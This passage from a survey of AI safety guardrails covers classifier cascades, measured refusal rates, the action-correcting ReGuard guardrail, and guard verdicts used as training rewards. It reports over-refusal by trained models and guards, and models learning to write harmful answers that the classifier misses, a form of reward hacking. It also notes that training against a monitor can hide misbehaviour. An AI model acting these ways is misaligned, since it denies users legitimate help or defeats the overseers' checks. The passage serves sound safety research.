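This is one reason for using two classifiers in sequence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in pictures, in which a first check that needed little computation rejected most of the candidates. Suppose the first classifier flags 98% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. It passes 98 harmful and 4,995 harmless outputs to the second classifier, which needs more computation but has to read only about 5% of the traffic. If the second classifier flags 97% of those harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones, the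 system blocks 95 harmful and 50 harmless outputs, as in the second row of the table.

The calculation is optimistic, because the harmless outputs that reach the second classifier are those the first already classified as dangerous. Using a second guard to catch harm that the first one missed has a similar weakness. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability of harm, on human-labelled responses. Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with high confidence. Of those 30, the open guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 missed 16 and 15. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about 3 of the 30.

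A classifier is therefore best combined with a detector that uses different information. In the experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's also worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

### Measured refusals and costs

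Sharma and colleagues tested their system on held-out attempts to get forbidden information about chemical weapons. The system refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and a method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the questions.

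| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

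The last design requires much less additional computation than the first. If the first adds 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as the original system did, the last adds about 0.8%. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which *Exstill* (2026) quotes in a survey of how developers screen their traffic.

The evidence that the last design is also the hardest to get round is weaker. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 5.6 per 198,000, which would be worse than the first design's. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

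The 0.05% refusal rate includes justified refusals, and it does not measure how much harm the guard misses. If 1 request in 1,000 led to a forbidden answer, a guard that stops 1 in 2,000 would miss at least half of those answers. Such answers are probably much rarer in this narrow field, partly because the language model itself declines many of the requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may meet far more refusals than average.

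A language model's own refusals vary even more. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins:

| Model | Refused to engage with toxins | Refused to engage with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but almost six times as many harmless sequences, so a high refusal rate on dangerous material doesn't require many wrongful refusals. *BioFirewall* also warns against counting a refusal as a detection, since a model can refuse without assessing the sequence.

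OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which outputs its slower "Safety Reasoner" should assess, according to *Exstill*. The reasoner sometimes runs alongside the model to avoid delaying its output. It may then find harm only after the user has seen it, so it no longer works as a shield. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, uses tools outside the company, and says this takes significant computing power.

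### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

A chatbot can usually refuse without causing harm, but a refusal doesn't help a car that is heading for an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. ReGuard is a fine-tuned language model with only a billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates where each possible action would lead.

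ReGuard learns from a simulator, which reports a *margin* after every action. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. A negative margin means failure. Training moves the value Q of an action towards the target

```
(1 − γ) · margin  +  γ · min( margin, best Q in the next situation )
```

Ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards. This version takes a minimum instead, so Q estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose γ is 0.9, an action leaves the car 6 metres from an obstacle, and the best value in the next situation is −1. The target is

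0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.3.

ReGuard would learn to block this action, even though the car is still 6 metres clear. But if the best next value were −0.5, the target would be +0.15 and ReGuard would allow the action. A γ closer to 1 makes this kind of error smaller.

During use, ReGuard lets an action through if its Q is positive and otherwise executes the action with the highest Q. It therefore combines a monitor and a backup controller that were trained together. If the output must be a sentence, the system adds the safety values to an ordinary language model's scores for the next token, which keeps the text fluent.

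One of the three test tasks shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A shopping agent had to get a seven-item cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. In one run, an agent without a guardrail first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, which left items costing $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. The third removal lowered the total from $377.44 to $362.97 but made failure unavoidable, because removing the two most expensive remaining items would still have left a total of $50.99. ReGuard chose a different set of items to remove and ended at $40.94.

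ReGuard and GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, each succeeded with seven of eight different carts. Three small models without safety training each succeeded with four or five. With so few carts, the differences could easily be due to chance.

The driving task is more informative. The agent steered a car past obstacles at a constant speed, so it couldn't brake. When ReGuard steered, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given exact positions instead of text succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5%, though newer models or longer reasoning might do better.

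As a monitor, ReGuard approved 99% of the safe actions but flagged only 56% of the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues attribute the misses to ReGuard overestimating its ability to recover.

They also used ReGuard to protect three other language models that steered the car, and compared it with a guard like Llama Guard, trained on driving data. That guard could only stop the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate, because a stopped run can't end in a crash, but the agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped. The guard's training labels recorded only whether the next action caused a crash, so it raised the alarm too late for the car to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, without access to their internals.

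In the third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. When it intervened only in dangerous situations, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The experimenters told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so this task tested its ability to persuade the driver rather than to find the safe action.

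ReGuard is hard to apply more widely mainly because it needs a simulator that can detect harm. Such simulators exist for driving and shopping budgets, but not for the consequences of medical advice. The guardrail also enforces only the safety rule it was trained on. It responds to danger better than refusing does, but it still has a failure rate of almost 19% in a simple driving task and lacks the guarantee that a computed shield provides.

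### Using a guard's verdict as a reward

A guard can also grade a language model's answers during training, so that the model learns to write fewer answers that need blocking. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests two ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The experimenters first generated eight answers to each training prompt, all of which were harmful requests. They dropped a prompt if its eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the model learns little from such prompts.

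The first reward used only the guard. The model received 1 if the guard classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal is always safe, so a model can earn the full reward by refusing every request.

The second, "hybrid" reward added a separate model that scores how helpful an answer is. Let H be that score:

```
Unsafe reasoning or answer:   the lower of −10 and H
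Refusal:                      the lower of −5 and H
Anything else:                H
```

If H is 3, a safe and useful answer earns 3, a refusal earns −5, and an unsafe answer earns −10. The model scores highest by giving a safe answer that is still of some use, such as explaining a danger without giving instructions.

The sizes of the penalties also determine how much risk the model learns to take. If the guard judges an attempted answer unsafe with probability q, the average reward for trying is 3 − 13q. This is better than refusing whenever q is below 8/13, about 62%. A designer who thinks this is too risky can reduce the penalty for refusals or increase the penalty for unsafe answers.

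The table gives the results for the model without written reasoning. Two other models judged safety, so that the guard would not evaluate a model it had helped train.

| Training | Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Win rate on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
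| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only reward produced a model that refused nearly everything in the safety test. Its scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only safety and general ability could have missed the problem. The hybrid reward avoided this problem, but with written reasoning, the model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The two judges' safety scores for the hybrid model also differed by more than 11 points, which is a good reason not to rely on only one judge.

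Both rewards penalised unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers. Training against a monitor can make misbehaviour harder to detect without removing it. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, from its automated graders. The graders therefore put no direct pressure on the reasoning, which remains available for monitoring.

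*Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, can remain a problem even when the reward includes helpfulness. Lee and colleagues trained two models with Jev's probability that an answer was safe as the reward for harmful prompts. On other prompts, the reward penalised refusals, and in some runs it also included a helpfulness score. Each cell gives the results of two training runs:

| Model and reward | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | Answers preferred over the original model's |
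|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, safety probability | 4.0% and 15.3% | 25.6% and 15.7% | 22.7% and 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7% and 3.3% | 42.8% and 22.9% | 59.4% and 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, safety probability | 5.3% and 4.7% | 47.8% and 76.9% | 16.8% and 19.7% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7% and 11.7% | 70.2% and 26.6% | 44.1% and 46.5% |

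The helpfulness score made ordinary answers much better, but one of the two Qwen runs still refused 70% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Refusal rates could differ by more than 40 percentage points between two runs with the same settings, so a developer should train several models and test each for over-refusal before choosing one.

### Harm that the classifier misses

A language model can raise its reward by writing harmful answers that the classifier fails to block, just as a learner in a control task can learn to take dangerous shortcuts that a learned shield misses.

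Lee and colleagues measured this by counting harmful answers that Jev passed with high confidence. A different guard model, which had no influence on the reward, decided which answers were harmful. When the reward was Jev's probability, the share of such answers fell in all 11 training runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. Training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, so the missed harm made up a growing share of the total even as the total fell.

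Rounding the verdict to 1 for "probably safe" and 0 for "probably harmful" changed the result. In both Llama runs, confidently missed harm increased, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Yet on a standard test of harmful requests, the share these models answered fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so anyone relying on the usual benchmark would have judged the training a success.

Rounding the probability discards information the model could learn from. An answer with a 45% chance of being harmful gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so training doesn't push the model from the first toward the second. Training also works by comparing eight answers to the same prompt. With the rounded reward, all eight received the same score in 92% of cases, so the model learned nothing from them. With the probability as the reward, this happened in 70% to 75% of cases. A developer who has the probability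 should use it as the reward, although the comparison covers only two rounded runs with one language model.

These counts depend on which answers another classifier labelled harmful. When people reviewed a sample of answers that Jev had confidently passed and the other classifier had flagged, they judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The reviewers often disagreed, so many of the supposed misses were borderline cases.

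Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten harmful answers that people found among those Jev had confidently passed. Ten answers are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but these misses are a reason to have people read some of the outputs that every automated judge approves. Lee and colleagues recommend such reviews, and also recommend retesting the classifier whenever its supplier updates it. Running a new version of Jev on all 4,324 of their test items cost 14 cents.
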